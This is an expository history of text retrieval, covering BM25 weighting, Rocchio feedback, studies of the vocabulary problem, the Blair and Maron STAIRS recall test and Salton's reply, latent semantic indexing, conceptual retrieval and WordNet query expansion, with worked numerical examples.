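### BM25: rarity, saturation and length

Multiplying tf by idf makes ten occurrences of a word worth ten times as much as one. BM25, which Robertson and his colleagues developed in an experimental system named Okapi, limits the effect of repetition and also allows for the length of the document. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, give the formula. Each query word that occurs in the document adds

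w × tf ÷ [ k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl ÷ avdl) + tf ]

and the document's score is the sum of these amounts. Here dl is the length of the document, avdl is the average length in the collection, and k₁ and b are settings that the operator chooses. "BM" stands for "best match".

Rarity comes in through w. Without any relevance judgements, this is the weight from the last section but one, with 0.5 added above and below to keep the result finite:

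w = log [ (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5) ]

The fraction containing tf produces saturation, meaning that the weight levels off as a word is repeated. In the underlying theory, a document is either about the concept a word stands for or not, and authors use the word more often when it is. The count is then only evidence of what the document is about, and after several occurrences one more adds little. In a document of average length with k₁ = 2, the weight is a third of w for one occurrence, half for two and five-sixths for ten, and it never exceeds w.

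The part with dl corrects for document length. The system should discount repeated words if a document is long because its author is wordy, but not if it is long because it covers more material. Real collections contain both kinds of document, so BM25 makes a partial correction, controlled by b, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. Length had mattered little in tests on abstracts, which are all about the same size, but it became important when TREC introduced large collections of full text.

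The theory doesn't determine the values of k₁ and b. Robertson and Zaragoza report that k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8 have worked well in experiments, but the best values depend on the documents and queries.

### One query, with and without a synonym

Suppose that the collection of 10,000 documents consists of short notes with an average length of 10 words. Two of them are:

- A: Prefabricated housing for cold climates. Builders assemble prefabricated panels in two days.
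- B: Remove the pump housing and clean the housing.

For the searcher's query, "prefabricated housing", w is 6.86 for "prefabricated" and 2.94 for "housing", using natural logarithms. With k₁ = 2 and b = 0.5, the expression in k₁ is 2.2 for document A, which has 12 words, and 1.8 for document B, which has 8.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for "prefabricated" | 6.86 × 2 ÷ 4.2 = 3.27 | 0 |
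| Points for "housing" | 2.94 × 1 ÷ 3.2 = 0.92 | 2.94 × 2 ÷ 3.8 = 1.55 |
| Score for "prefabricated housing" | 4.19 | 1.55 |
| Score for "prebuilt housing" | 0.92 | 1.55 |

Document A wins easily. Saturation protects its lead, since document B could repeat "housing" a hundred times and still get no more than 2.94.

In the last row, the searcher types "prebuilt" instead. The need and the documents are the same, but document A loses 78% of its score and drops below the note about the pump.

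Plain counting would have given the two documents one point each for "prebuilt housing". With weighting, failing to match a rare word hurts a document's ranking more, because rare words count for so much of the score.

### Rocchio's relevance feedback

A searcher who sees both documents can tell at once which is useful. In the 1960s J. J. Rocchio, who worked with Salton, devised a way to use that judgement. The searcher marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the system moves the query's vector towards the first group and away from the second:

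new Q = α × Q + β × (average of the relevant vectors) − γ × (average of the irrelevant vectors)

The settings α, β and γ determine how much the original query, the relevant documents and the irrelevant documents count. Suppose the searcher types "prebuilt housing" and marks document A as relevant and document B as irrelevant. The table uses plain word counts as weights, with α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25.

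| Term | Old query | Document A | Document B | New query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prebuilt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| housing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| prefabricated | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| panel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| cold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| pump | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |

"Prefabricated" now has the highest weight, although the searcher never typed it. The program's only evidence for the word is that it occurs twice in a document the searcher marked as relevant; it has no dictionary linking the word to "prebuilt". Robertson describes such marks as indirect evidence of the real need, and suggests that examples of relevant documents may be a more natural way to express a query than a description in words.

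The examples can also mislead. If someone who wants housing for the tropics marks document A because of the panels, "cold" still gets a weight of 0.75. A mark applies to the whole document, so the system needs several marks to identify the words that relevant documents share.

The theory of Robertson and Sparck Jones leads to feedback by another route, because marked documents allow the system to estimate p. If the searcher has marked R documents as relevant and r of them contain the word, the weight becomes

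w = log [ (r + 0.5)(N − R − n + r + 0.5) ÷ (n − r + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5) ]

If the searcher has marked no documents, r and R are zero and the formula reduces to the w in BM25. If "panel" occurs in 100 of the 10,000 documents, and in three of the four that the searcher marks, its weight rises from 4.59 to 5.47. Robertson and Zaragoza note that reweighting the query's own words seldom helps much, so systems also add words to the query. A common method multiplies r by w for every word in the marked documents and adds the ten or so words with the highest scores.

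Sparck Jones found that relevance weights did much better than her other devices, even with few judgements. But she had simulated the feedback from existing judgements, and she worried that real users might be unwilling to look at enough documents. Blind feedback needs no judgements from users because it treats the top 5 or 10 results as relevant. It improves results on average, but tends to fail on difficult queries, where the top results may be poor. After the search for "prebuilt housing", for example, it would start by treating the note about the pump as relevant.

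### What the formulas assume about meaning

Robertson and Zaragoza sum up the assumption about subject matter behind BM25 as "one word one topic". A document that uses the word "housing" often enough counts as being about housing, even if the word refers to the casing of a pump. The formula also treats query words as independent evidence, so a document that matches both "prefabricated" and "factory-made" scores twice for the same idea.

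BM25 also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "lead coatings on copper pipes" from "copper coatings on lead pipes". But researchers who added word positions to BM25 reported only small gains. Robertson and Zaragoza suspect that people could judge the relevance of many documents correctly even with the words scrambled, and that searchers add a word when a query would otherwise be ambiguous.

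These assumptions are crude, but applying them takes very little work. A thesaurus needs people to maintain it, and the automatic classes had to suit each collection. BM25 uses counts from the inverted index that a search system needs anyway.

Commercial services were slow to take up these methods. They were committed to Boolean searching, in which the searcher joins words with AND, OR and NOT, and a document either satisfies the expression or doesn't. Spärck Jones recalls that they doubted statistical methods would be useful, especially because the experiments were so small. The builders of the first web search engines had no such commitment, and AltaVista used tf and idf from the start, about 25 years after she proposed the weighting.

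## Measuring the gap between need and words, 1968 to 1990

BM25 scores documents against the words the searcher typed. It does not account for whether those words describe the need well, or whether an author would have used them. While Sparck Jones and Salton were improving the weights, other researchers studied where a searcher's words come from, how often two people choose the same word, and how much a search misses when they choose different ones.

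### Taylor's four levels of need

Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) drew on taped interviews with librarians who served specialists such as engineers. Taylor asked how one person can find out what another wants to know when the other can't describe it. He distinguished four levels, which shade into one another. The table illustrates them with an invented example of a planner at an aid agency who would find Kirk's paper on reed mat huts useful.

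| Level | Taylor's description | The planner |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | The actual need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | She is uneasy about a plan to house families in tents, but can't say why. |
| Conscious need | A rambling mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision | "The tents won't last through the rains and proper houses take too long. People there put up their own in days. Could we do something like that?" |
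| Formalised need | A qualified, rational statement of the question | "How can unskilled people build simple houses cheaply from local materials, with the parts made beforehand?" |
| Compromised need | The question as put to the system, recast to suit what its files can deliver | "Do you have anything on prefabricated housing?" |

The planner's question becomes clearer through the first three levels. At the fourth, she leaves out the cost, the local materials and the unskilled builders because she expects the library to have no heading more exact than prefabricated housing. A librarian who took her request literally would bring her books about factories.

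Taylor found that people tend to open with a precise question, sometimes a request for a particular publication, as if ashamed to show their ignorance. One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to be working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up searching for information on rat repellents.

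### What the reference librarian does

The librarian works back from the compromised need to the formalised one, and if possible to the conscious one, and only then plans a search. Taylor grouped the librarian's questions under five headings, which he called filters:

- the limits of the subject
- the person's purpose
- the person's background and position
- how the request fits the way the library organises its files
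- what kind of answer the person will accept

He thought purpose was probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they want it. If the librarian asks what the housing is for, the planner will mention the families, the rains and the lack of skilled builders. The librarian can then turn the recovered question into several new requests that suit the files, such as "huts", "matting" and "temporary shelters", one of which could lead to Kirk's paper.

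The conversation has to go both ways. One librarian, who had worked in radio engineering, told Taylor about a man interested in "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones, and the man rejected both before explaining that he meant the wrapped type. Another librarian said that putting a question in writing didn't help, because writing gives no feedback. The method also works less well when the person at the desk is asking for someone else, such as a vice president, and doesn't know why that person wants the information.

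Taylor's evidence was librarians' accounts of their own skill. He said that no quantitative data existed on the process, and he did not compare searches with and without an interview. The interview can also pull a need towards what the library happens to hold. One librarian said they redefined the problem to match the search strategy, a remark that Taylor thought could redefine librarianship if taken at face value. Many people never ask a librarian at all, and Taylor thought librarians couldn't meet even the existing demand. (AI systems that ask their users questions now attempt some of this work.)

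### Anomalous states of knowledge

Nicholas Belkin and two colleagues in Britain thought that retrieval systems asked searchers for a description of what they needed, which searchers usually couldn't give. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, start from what they call an anomalous state of knowledge, or ASK, in which a person facing a problem recognises that they don't know enough about some topic to solve it, but generally cannot specify what would put this right.

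Existing systems worked by "best match", returning the document whose representation was closest to that of the query. This treats the query as a rough description of the ideal document, but the person writing the query lacks the knowledge that the document's author sets out. The planner can write about tents and rain, but she can't describe a paper on weaving reed walls before construction starts, because she doesn't know that anyone does this.

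The argument is weaker for simple facts. Someone who wants the boiling point of benzene can describe the missing document exactly, except for one number. Belkin and colleagues accept that such cases occur but think they are not typical. They also credit relevance feedback with improving results, but object that its goal is still a query equivalent to the ideal document.

They proposed asking people to describe their problem instead of the information they wanted. A program would turn a description of two or three paragraphs into a network of linked words and choose a search strategy to suit the network's shape. It would then show the person an abstract, explain the choice, and revise the network based on their reaction.

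In a design study, Belkin and colleagues interviewed 27 people, 23 of whom were about to have a search done by a University of London service. They also took eight written queries from its files. A program linked words that occurred close together, adding 50 points to a link each time the two words were adjacent, 33 when they were elsewhere in the same sentence, and 25 when they were in neighbouring sentences of one paragraph. Seventeen of the 27 returned questionnaires about the resulting maps, which they generally found adequate, though with some links too weak.

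The researchers concluded that best match was intuitively appropriate for only two of the 35 cases. That figure depends on their own reading of the cases. They had done little work on the search strategies, so they couldn't show that the new method would find better documents. The program also didn't recognise synonyms, so a searcher who said "housing" would still have had trouble finding a document that used the word "hut".

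### How often two people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer, Gomez and Dumais measured the problem of synonyms directly at Bell Laboratories and published the results as *Statistical Semantics* in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). They asked people to describe or classify things that a computer user might refer to, then reduced each answer to a single word or short phrase. They kept the main verb from an instruction to another typist for text editing, and the first keyword for recipes.

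To measure agreement, they calculated the chance that two people picked at random had used the same term. If N people name a thing and n of them use a particular word, that word contributes

n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

and the chance of agreement is the sum over all the words. Suppose ten people name an editing operation. Four say "add", three say "insert" and the other three each say something different. The chance is (4 × 3 + 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.2. The actual results were:

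| Domain | People | Things named | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing, basic operations | 48 typing and high school students | 5 | 0.07 |
| Text editing, specific corrections | the same 48 | 25 | 0.11 |
| Common objects | 337 university students | 50 | 0.12 |
| Items for swap or sale | 30 homemakers | 64 | 0.14 |
| Main-course recipes | 24 cooks | 188 | 0.18 |

A command's designer and its user are two such people, so if the system accepts only the designer's word, an untrained user's first attempt will fail 82 to 93% of the time on these figures. The same group's 1987 paper, *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, puts the chance of agreement below 0.20 in all five domains it covers, which means a failure rate above 80%.

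Expertise made little difference. The expert cooks used a wider range of words than the novices and were no more consistent. For 24 of the 25 editing corrections, the name people gave most often differed from the one in the editor commonly used by Bell Laboratories staff. When the same kind of correction came up twice, even the same person had only a 0.34 chance of using the same verb both times.

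Furnas and colleagues gave each participant a specific thing to name. They left out users with no clear target because it is hard to put people in that state and hard to judge whether they succeed. The figures therefore measure disagreement over wording and don't include the difficulty Belkin described.

### Why more aliases mean more ambiguity

The 1987 paper recommends unlimited aliasing, in which a system accepts every word that users are known to apply to a thing. The 1983 study reports that hit rates could triple if designers chose the most popular names, accepted as many other words as possible, and allowed several guesses.

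But people use the same words for different things. These counts from the editing study show how often participants used three verbs for each basic operation:

| Operation | Times called "change" | Times called "remove" | Times called "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting | 22 | 21 | 0 |
| Replacing | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Moving | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| Transposing | 41 | 5 | 27 |

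"Reverse" is a safe alias for transposing, but "change" is not a safe alias for replacing. "Change" occurs 183 times, and only 60 of those refer to replacing, so a system that always takes it to mean "replace" will be wrong in the other 123 cases. Accepting "change" as an alias for all five operations raises recall, because the right one will always be among the system's guesses, but lowers precision, because four wrong ones will be there too. Furnas and colleagues suggest showing the guesses as a menu. This works when there are five operations to choose from, but a searcher whose alias brings in 5,000 documents has far more to read.

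Longer descriptions did much better, at least with human readers. The descriptions of common objects averaged eight words, and when 25 other people tried to guess the objects from them, they were right about 80% of the time. A reader can combine several loose clues and knowledge of the world to work out what someone means, although no single word would have been enough. (Three of the group later helped to develop latent semantic indexing, which uses patterns of words across documents to match different wordings.)

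### The STAIRS test

The naming studies estimated how single words would fail in imagined systems. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a system in use. The defence team in a large corporate lawsuit was using IBM's STAIRS to search just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. STAIRS stored the full text and allowed Boolean searches. A searcher could require words to occur in the same document, paragraph or sentence, or next to each other.

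The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the system turned these into queries. A lawyer graded the retrieved documents as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for further searches as often as they liked. The lawyers had stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, which meant they believed they had at least that share.

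The researchers then had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have needed to be very large. Instead, they drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents hadn't come from their own searches.

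Suppose a search finds 20 relevant documents. The researchers then sample 100 of the 1,000 documents in a part of the collection rich in relevant material, and find eight relevant documents that the search missed. They would estimate that this part holds 80 missed documents, which gives a recall of 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. Any relevant documents missed elsewhere in the collection would lower the figure, so the method gives an upper limit on recall, subject to sampling error.

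Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The best search found 78.7% of the relevant documents and the worst found 2.8%. To test whether the paralegals were causing the low recall, they had the lawyers repeat five of the searches. The lawyers' recall averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

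### How the documents escaped

One request concerned an accident that was a subject of the lawsuit. The paralegals searched for "accident" with relevant proper names. Blair and Maron later found documents that called the accident an "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty", often without any of the names. One letter referred to "the subject of your last letter", and the minutes of a meeting began with someone saying that everyone knew why they were there. Other documents discussed only the technical causes, or described the situation before the accident.

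Some subjects had several unrelated names. A search for "trap correction" missed documents that called the same thing "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" or "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours at the terminal finding these names, and stopped because they ran out of time. Documents relevant to "steel quantity" simply gave the number of girders or beams. Searches also missed documents containing misspellings such as "guage".

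A thesaurus could list "incident" beside "accident", but it couldn't reasonably list "the subject of your last letter". To explain such cases, Blair's later book *Language and Representation in Information Retrieval* (1990) drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy of language, in which the meaning of a word lies in how people use it in their activities. The phrase referred to the accident only because two people were already writing to each other about it. An outsider would need to know about their correspondence to understand it, let alone predict it.

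The size of the collection added to the problem. Many single words retrieved over 10,000 documents, so the searchers added more words with AND, and each addition excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose the chance that a searcher thinks of a word is 0.6 and the chance that a relevant document contains it is 0.7. For a second word the chances are 0.5 and 0.6. The chance of finding a relevant document with both words is then

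0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five words and a chance of 0.7 at every step, it falls to 0.028. The calculation treats the chances as independent, but words on one subject tend to occur together, so the real decline would usually be slower. Still, queries with four or five words joined by AND were common in the test.

Ranking by BM25 would have avoided part of this, since a document can score without containing every query word. It would not have helped find minutes that contained none of them.

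### Salton's objections

Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, argued that finding only about 20% of the relevant documents was normal for searches with such high precision, and that Blair and Maron had drawn the wrong conclusions from it. He did not dispute the figure itself. Blair and Maron had suggested that manual indexing would be preferable and had remarked that full-text searching is never done well, but they had not compared STAIRS with a manual index, or a large collection with a small one.

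Salton supplied comparisons from other tests. Medlars, a service of the US National Library of Medicine, relied on expert indexers and a controlled vocabulary for over 700,000 documents. Its high-precision searches performed almost the same as STAIRS. Cleverdon directed a NASA test that compared four ways of indexing 44,000 documents. The table shows the two basic ways, and the other two added terms to these.

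| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| STAIRS, full text | 20% | 79% |
| Medlars, high-precision searches | 19% | 80% |
| Medlars, high-recall searches | 89% | 20% |
| NASA, words in titles and abstracts | 78% | 63% |
| NASA, controlled terms assigned by people | 56% | 74% |

Salton concluded that lawyers who wanted high recall should have used broader queries. The high-recall searches in Medlars returned 500 to 600 documents each, which is a lot to read but far fewer than Blair and Maron feared. Salton also thought STAIRS would do better with weights calculated from the whole collection.

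Blair and Maron had anticipated the argument that the searchers were to blame. They agreed that some combination of words will retrieve almost any set of documents, but compared expecting the user to find it to selling a lock and leaving the buyer to work out the combination. They had found many of the missing documents themselves, but it took eight people, six months and almost half a million dollars. Even then, they thought they might have found fewer than half of the documents the searches had missed.

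Salton was right that the test gave no evidence in favour of manual indexing. The NASA result, like Cranfield 2, favours plain words. His comparisons are less convincing as evidence about the lawsuit. Scientists write titles and abstracts to tell strangers what a paper is about, but the people who wrote the memos and minutes had no such aim. Salton attributed the manageable output of Medlars to the variety of its subjects. All 350,000 pages in STAIRS concerned a single lawsuit, so a broad query was much less able to separate the relevant documents from the rest.

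### A failure the searcher cannot see

Salton's article does not address the difference between the 20% of the relevant documents that the lawyers found and the 75% that they thought they had found. The lawyers' judgement of individual documents was sound. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again without telling them, their grades were almost identical. They could recognise a relevant document, but they couldn't remember 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing.

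The lawyers could not tell from their results that relevant documents were missing. About four in five of the documents they received were relevant, so the system appeared to work well. Other failures are easier to notice. A user who types an unknown command gets no response and tries another word, and a searcher whose ambiguous query returns irrelevant documents can add a word to exclude them. But a list of good documents looks much the same whether it contains most of the relevant ones or a fifth of them. The lawyers could have kept searching, but they stopped because they believed they had enough.

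The documents the searches missed also differed from those they found. Critics of the company's conduct tended to write "accident", while those involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". A search for "accident" was therefore more likely to find the critics' accounts than those of the people involved.

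## Concepts from co-occurrence and concepts written as knowledge, 1980 to 2012

A search for "accident" will find minutes that say "unfortunate situation" only if the system links the two expressions. From about 1980, researchers tried to supply such links in two ways. Some calculated them from the documents, as the Cambridge group had tried to do with its word classes. Others wrote meaning down by hand in dictionaries and databases that a program could consult, hoping to record how the things in a text are related as well as what they are.

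### Latent semantic indexing

Furnas, Landauer and Dumais, who had measured how rarely two people choose the same word, went on to develop latent semantic indexing with Scott Deerwester and Richard Harshman. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) treats the words in a document as a small sample of what someone might have written on its topic. Another author would have picked different words, so the task is to estimate which words belong with a document, including those that do not occur in it.

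Suppose "access" and "retrieval" each occur in 100 documents, and 95 of the documents containing "access" also contain "retrieval". It is reasonable to guess that the other five lack "retrieval" only by an accident of wording, and to return them in a search for "retrieval". Latent semantic indexing applies this reasoning to all the words and documents at once, and it can use indirect links. "Prefabricated" and "factory-made" may never occur in the same document, but if both often occur with "panel" and "assembly", the method will treat them as similar.

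Despite the name, the method has no access to meanings. By "semantic structure", Deerwester and colleagues mean only the correlations between words across documents.

The program starts with a term-document matrix, a table with a row for each word and a column for each document. Each cell gives the number of times the word occurs in the document, so the columns are document vectors like Salton's. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix X into three others:

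X = T₀ × S₀ × D₀′

T₀ has a row for each word and D₀ has a row for each document. The mark after D₀ means that its rows and columns are swapped. S₀ contains positive numbers, called singular values, in decreasing order. Each singular value belongs to one dimension, which is roughly a pattern of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The larger the value, the more of the table that pattern accounts for. Multiplying the three matrices gives back X exactly.

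The program then truncates them. It keeps only the k largest singular values, with the matching columns of T₀ and D₀, and multiplies again:

X̂ = T × S × D′

X̂ is the closest table to X that k dimensions can produce, measured by the sum of squared differences. Deerwester and colleagues wanted an approximation rather than an exact copy because they thought some of the zeros in X should be ones. The program loses real distinctions between subjects if k is too small and reproduces accidents of wording if k is too large.

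Each word and each document is now a list of k numbers, which gives it a position in a space with k dimensions. The program places a query there as if it were a very short document. If q is the query's column of word counts, its position is

q̂ = q′ × T × S⁻¹

The program adds up the rows of T for the query's words and divides each total by the singular value for that dimension. To compare the query with a document, it multiplies both positions by the singular values, so that stronger patterns count for more, and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

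### Nine titles and one query

Deerwester and colleagues illustrate this with the titles of nine technical memoranda. Five are about how people use computers and four are about graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The index contains the 12 words that occur in more than one title, such as "human", "computer", "user", "system" and "trees". The researchers chose the titles and words so that two dimensions would be enough.

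The query is "human computer interaction". "Interaction" isn't in the index, so the program uses the other two words. In T, "human" has the values (0.22, −0.11) and "computer" has (0.24, 0.04), which add up to (0.46, −0.07). Dividing these sums by the singular values, 3.34 and 2.54, gives the query's position, (0.14, −0.03).

The title "The EPS user interface management system" contains neither word. Its position is (0.46, −0.13). After multiplication by the singular values, the query is back at (0.46, −0.07) and the title is at (1.54, −0.33). Their cosine is

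(0.46 × 1.54 + 0.07 × 0.33) ÷ (0.465 × 1.575) = 0.998

where 0.465 and 1.575 are the lengths of the two arrows. The same calculation for the other titles, from the published figures, gives these results:

| Title | Query words in the title | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Human machine interface for Lab ABC computer applications | 2 | 1.00 |
| The EPS user interface management system | 0 | 1.00 |
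| System and human system engineering testing of EPS | 1 | 0.99 |
| A survey of user opinion of computer system response time | 1 | 0.94 |
| Relation of user-perceived response time to error measurement | 0 | 0.90 |
| Each of the four titles on graph theory | 0 | below 0.1 |

Word matching would find three of the five relevant titles, while latent semantic indexing finds all five and still keeps the graph theory titles far from the query. The EPS title ranks near the top because "interface", "system", "user" and "EPS" all occur in other titles that contain "human" or "computer".

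In the reconstructed table X̂, the program's estimate for "human" in the EPS title is 0.38, compared with 0 in X. For the title about the Lab ABC interface, which does contain the word, the value falls from 1 to 0.16. This title shares fewer words with the others, so the two strongest patterns account for little of it. The method can therefore associate a word more strongly with a document that lacks it than with one that contains it, a drawback for anyone searching for an exact word.

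### A gain on one collection and none on the other

For real collections, Deerwester and colleagues used 100 dimensions. On MED, a collection of 1,033 medical abstracts with 30 queries, precision averaged over nine levels of recall was 0.51 with latent semantic indexing and 0.45 with plain word matching, an improvement of 13%. The largest gains came at high recall. Word matching already finds the first few relevant documents, because they usually contain the query's words.

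CISI contains 1,460 abstracts on information science, with 35 queries. Average precision was 0.11 for both methods. SMART, the system built by Salton's group, scored 0.14, apparently because it reduced words to their stems, so that "index" and "indexing" counted as the same word. Deerwester and colleagues repeated their analysis with SMART's terms and also got 0.14, so the decomposition did not improve average precision on this collection.

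They thought CISI was a poor test, because its abstracts are all on similar subjects, many of its queries are vague and some of its relevance judgements look wrong. But they also had doubts about MED. Its compilers had apparently pooled the results of thorough keyword searches for the 30 queries, which would make the subjects unusually easy to separate. (It would also favour word matching, since a relevant document without any of the keywords would not be in the collection.)

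The gain on MED is also less impressive because both methods used raw word counts, and Salton had achieved a gain of about the same size just by adding idf to such counts. Deerwester and colleagues expected weighting to improve their method too. They chose the number of dimensions by trying several and keeping the one that retrieved best. With 10 dimensions, precision on MED was only 0.25.

### Why one point per word suits synonyms

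Latent semantic indexing gives each word a single point in the space. This works well for synonyms, because words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. But a word with two unrelated meanings is placed at the weighted average of both. In a collection about buildings and pumps, "housing" would lie between the two subjects. Deerwester and colleagues give the example of "bank", and warn of serious distortion if none of the word's real meanings is like the average. Word matching is cruder but distorts less, since it returns documents that use the word in any of its meanings.

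The other words in a query can partly correct this. In the query "prefabricated housing", for example, "prefabricated" moves the query towards the buildings. Deerwester and colleagues wanted to detect a word's separate meanings and give each its own point, but had not found a satisfactory way to do it.

The method was also slow. Nearly every document has some similarity to every query, so the program can't use an inverted index to narrow the search and has to compare the query with every document. Repeating the decomposition for each new document would have taken too long, so Deerwester and colleagues suggested placing new documents at the average position of their words. They did not know how many documents they could add this way before the whole space needed recalculating.

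Landauer and Dumais (1997) presented the method as a theory of how people learn. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, they report that it acquired English vocabulary from a large body of text at about the same rate as schoolchildren, using only the way words occur together. Learned embeddings later relied on the same kind of evidence.

### Schank's conceptual retrieval

Correlations between words don't record who did what to whom. Roger Schank, who led an artificial intelligence group at Yale, thought a retrieval system needed this information and would have to understand what it read. He and his students Kolodner and DeJong set out the idea in *Conceptual Information Retrieval* (1980). Their system would analyse documents and questions in ordinary language, organise its own memory, and work out where to look in it.

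Schank had already devised a notation, conceptual dependency, that was meant to give sentences with the same meaning the same form. It reduces actions to a small set of primitives. *Conceptual dependency and its descendants* describes the primitive PTRANS, which stands for moving a physical object. It has four slots, with restrictions on what can fill them. "Villagers carried reed mats from the marsh to the building site" and "The building site got its reed mats from the marsh, on the backs of villagers" would both fill the slots like this:

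| Slot | Filler |
|---|---|
| ACTOR (a person or animal) | villagers |
| OBJECT (a physical object) | reed mats |
| FROM (a place) | marsh |
| TO (a place) | building site |

The primitive has rules attached to it that add facts missing from the text, such as that the mats are now at the building site. With enough such rules, a search for terrorism could find a report of a hijacking that never uses the word "terrorism".

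Gerald DeJong's program FRUMP read stories from the United Press International news wire. It had a "sketchy script" for each kind of event it could handle, and looked for an interpretation of the story that fitted the script's predictions. It correctly identified the main theme of 10% of the stories, at an average of 20 seconds each. DeJong claimed that 50% was possible in theory.

Janet Kolodner's program CYRUS, described in *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory*, stored and retrieved events using a design based on a theory of how people recall episodes from their own lives. Its best-known material was the career of Cyrus Vance, the US Secretary of State. When asked whether Vance's wife had ever met the wife of the Israeli prime minister, CYRUS inferred that they would have met at a social occasion during an official visit, searched for such occasions, and found a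 state dinner. It could do this without a record of the two women meeting. CYRUS became part of a combined retrieval system called CyFr, which could handle only the kinds of events that people had described to it in advance.

### Matching relations as well as words

Others borrowed one part of this programme, the relations between concepts. Khoo (1997) reviews their work and explains the aim with the example "Harry loves Sally". Word matching cannot distinguish this from "Sally loves Harry, but Harry hates Sally". Relation matching also checks that Harry is the one who loves Sally. It addresses the same problem as the roles and links of the 1950s, but a computer, not an indexer, identifies the relations.

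Some builders followed Schank in converting whole texts into structures of concepts and relations. Their systems covered X-ray reports, patent claims, news of corporate takeovers and texts on astronomy. Each was limited to a narrow field because its builders had to code much of the knowledge by hand. Khoo could not tell how effective the systems were, because nobody had tested them in a way that allowed comparison with the best word matching.

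Experiments with simpler relations allowed such a comparison. Several researchers used grammar to identify which words in a sentence modify which others. This usually improved a standard average of precision by less than 10%, and in one experiment it made results worse. Joel Fagan got improvements of 2 to 23% with phrases he chose statistically, without grammar. A program by Gay and Croft correctly interpreted about 76% of compound nouns, such as "junior college", but they judged that interpreting them was unlikely to improve retrieval much.

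Khoo's doctoral research focused on cause and effect. His program found about 68% of the causal relations that *Wall Street Journal* articles expressed clearly within a sentence or across two adjacent sentences, and about 72% of the relations it reported were correct. Matching causal relations improved retrieval by 2.9%, but only when he adjusted the weights for each query using a user's relevance judgements. It did no better than checking whether the words occurred close together.

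He attributes such results partly to the fact that the words alone usually make the relation between them clear. If "eat" and "apple" occur in the same sentence, the apple is almost certainly what someone eats, so a program gains nothing by confirming it. The stock example of lead coatings on copper pipes is unusual because copper coatings on lead pipes are also plausible.

Causal matching was most useful when the program left one side of the relation open. For "smoking causes cancer", searching for anything that smoking causes, or anything that causes cancer, worked better than searching for the complete relation. An open side allows for synonyms and for a cause that the author names in another sentence. It also suits a searcher who wants to know the consequences of the Gulf War but can't name them in advance, which is close to the situation Belkin described.

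### Voorhees's tests of WordNet

WordNet offered written knowledge that wasn't limited to one field. George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton built it by hand. WordNet groups words into sets of strict synonyms, called synsets, and links the synsets by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is part of". A word with several senses belongs to several synsets.

A search system can use WordNet to expand a query with related words, but it first has to choose the sense of each word it expands. The noun "swing" has six senses. For the child's toy, following every link one step adds words such as "plaything", "playground" and "trapeze". For the golf stroke, it can add "slice", "drive" and "putt". If the system chooses the wrong sense, nearly every word it adds will be about the wrong subject.

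At the first TREC, Ellen Voorhees of Siemens let a program choose the synonyms, and the results improved for some queries and got worse for others. *On Expanding Query Vectors with Lexically Related Words* describes her next attempt, in 1993, in which she chose the synsets herself. She regarded this as an upper limit on what a fully automatic procedure could achieve. She chose an average of 2.7 synsets for each of 50 topics, which added about 13 new words per topic. The added words had half the weight of the original ones.

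| | Original topics | Expanded topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.3408 | 0.3397 |
| Relevant documents in the first 100 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| Relevant documents in the first 1,000 | 161.4 | 161.3 |

Giving the added words more weight, or following longer chains of links, made the average worse. One topic was investment in biotechnology around the world. WordNet had entries for "investment" and "capital" but none for "biotechnology", so Voorhees used "biomedical science" and "gene" instead. The expanded query overemphasized money, and the number of relevant documents in the first 100 fell from 52 to 33. WordNet also lacked entries for "toxic waste", "genetic engineering" and the National Rifle Association, which were all important to topics in the tests.

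Voorhees attributed the lack of improvement mainly to TREC topics being long, detailed descriptions that often already contain the most important related words. *Query Expansion using Lexical-Semantic Relations* (Voorhees, 1994) supports this explanation. Expansion again made little difference for full descriptions, but it significantly improved results for less developed queries when a person chose the concepts. Nobody had yet devised an automatic procedure that could choose nearly as well, and expansion with automatically chosen synsets could make results worse.

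Automatic expansion can help short queries the most, but short queries also give a program the fewest clues about which sense of a word to expand.

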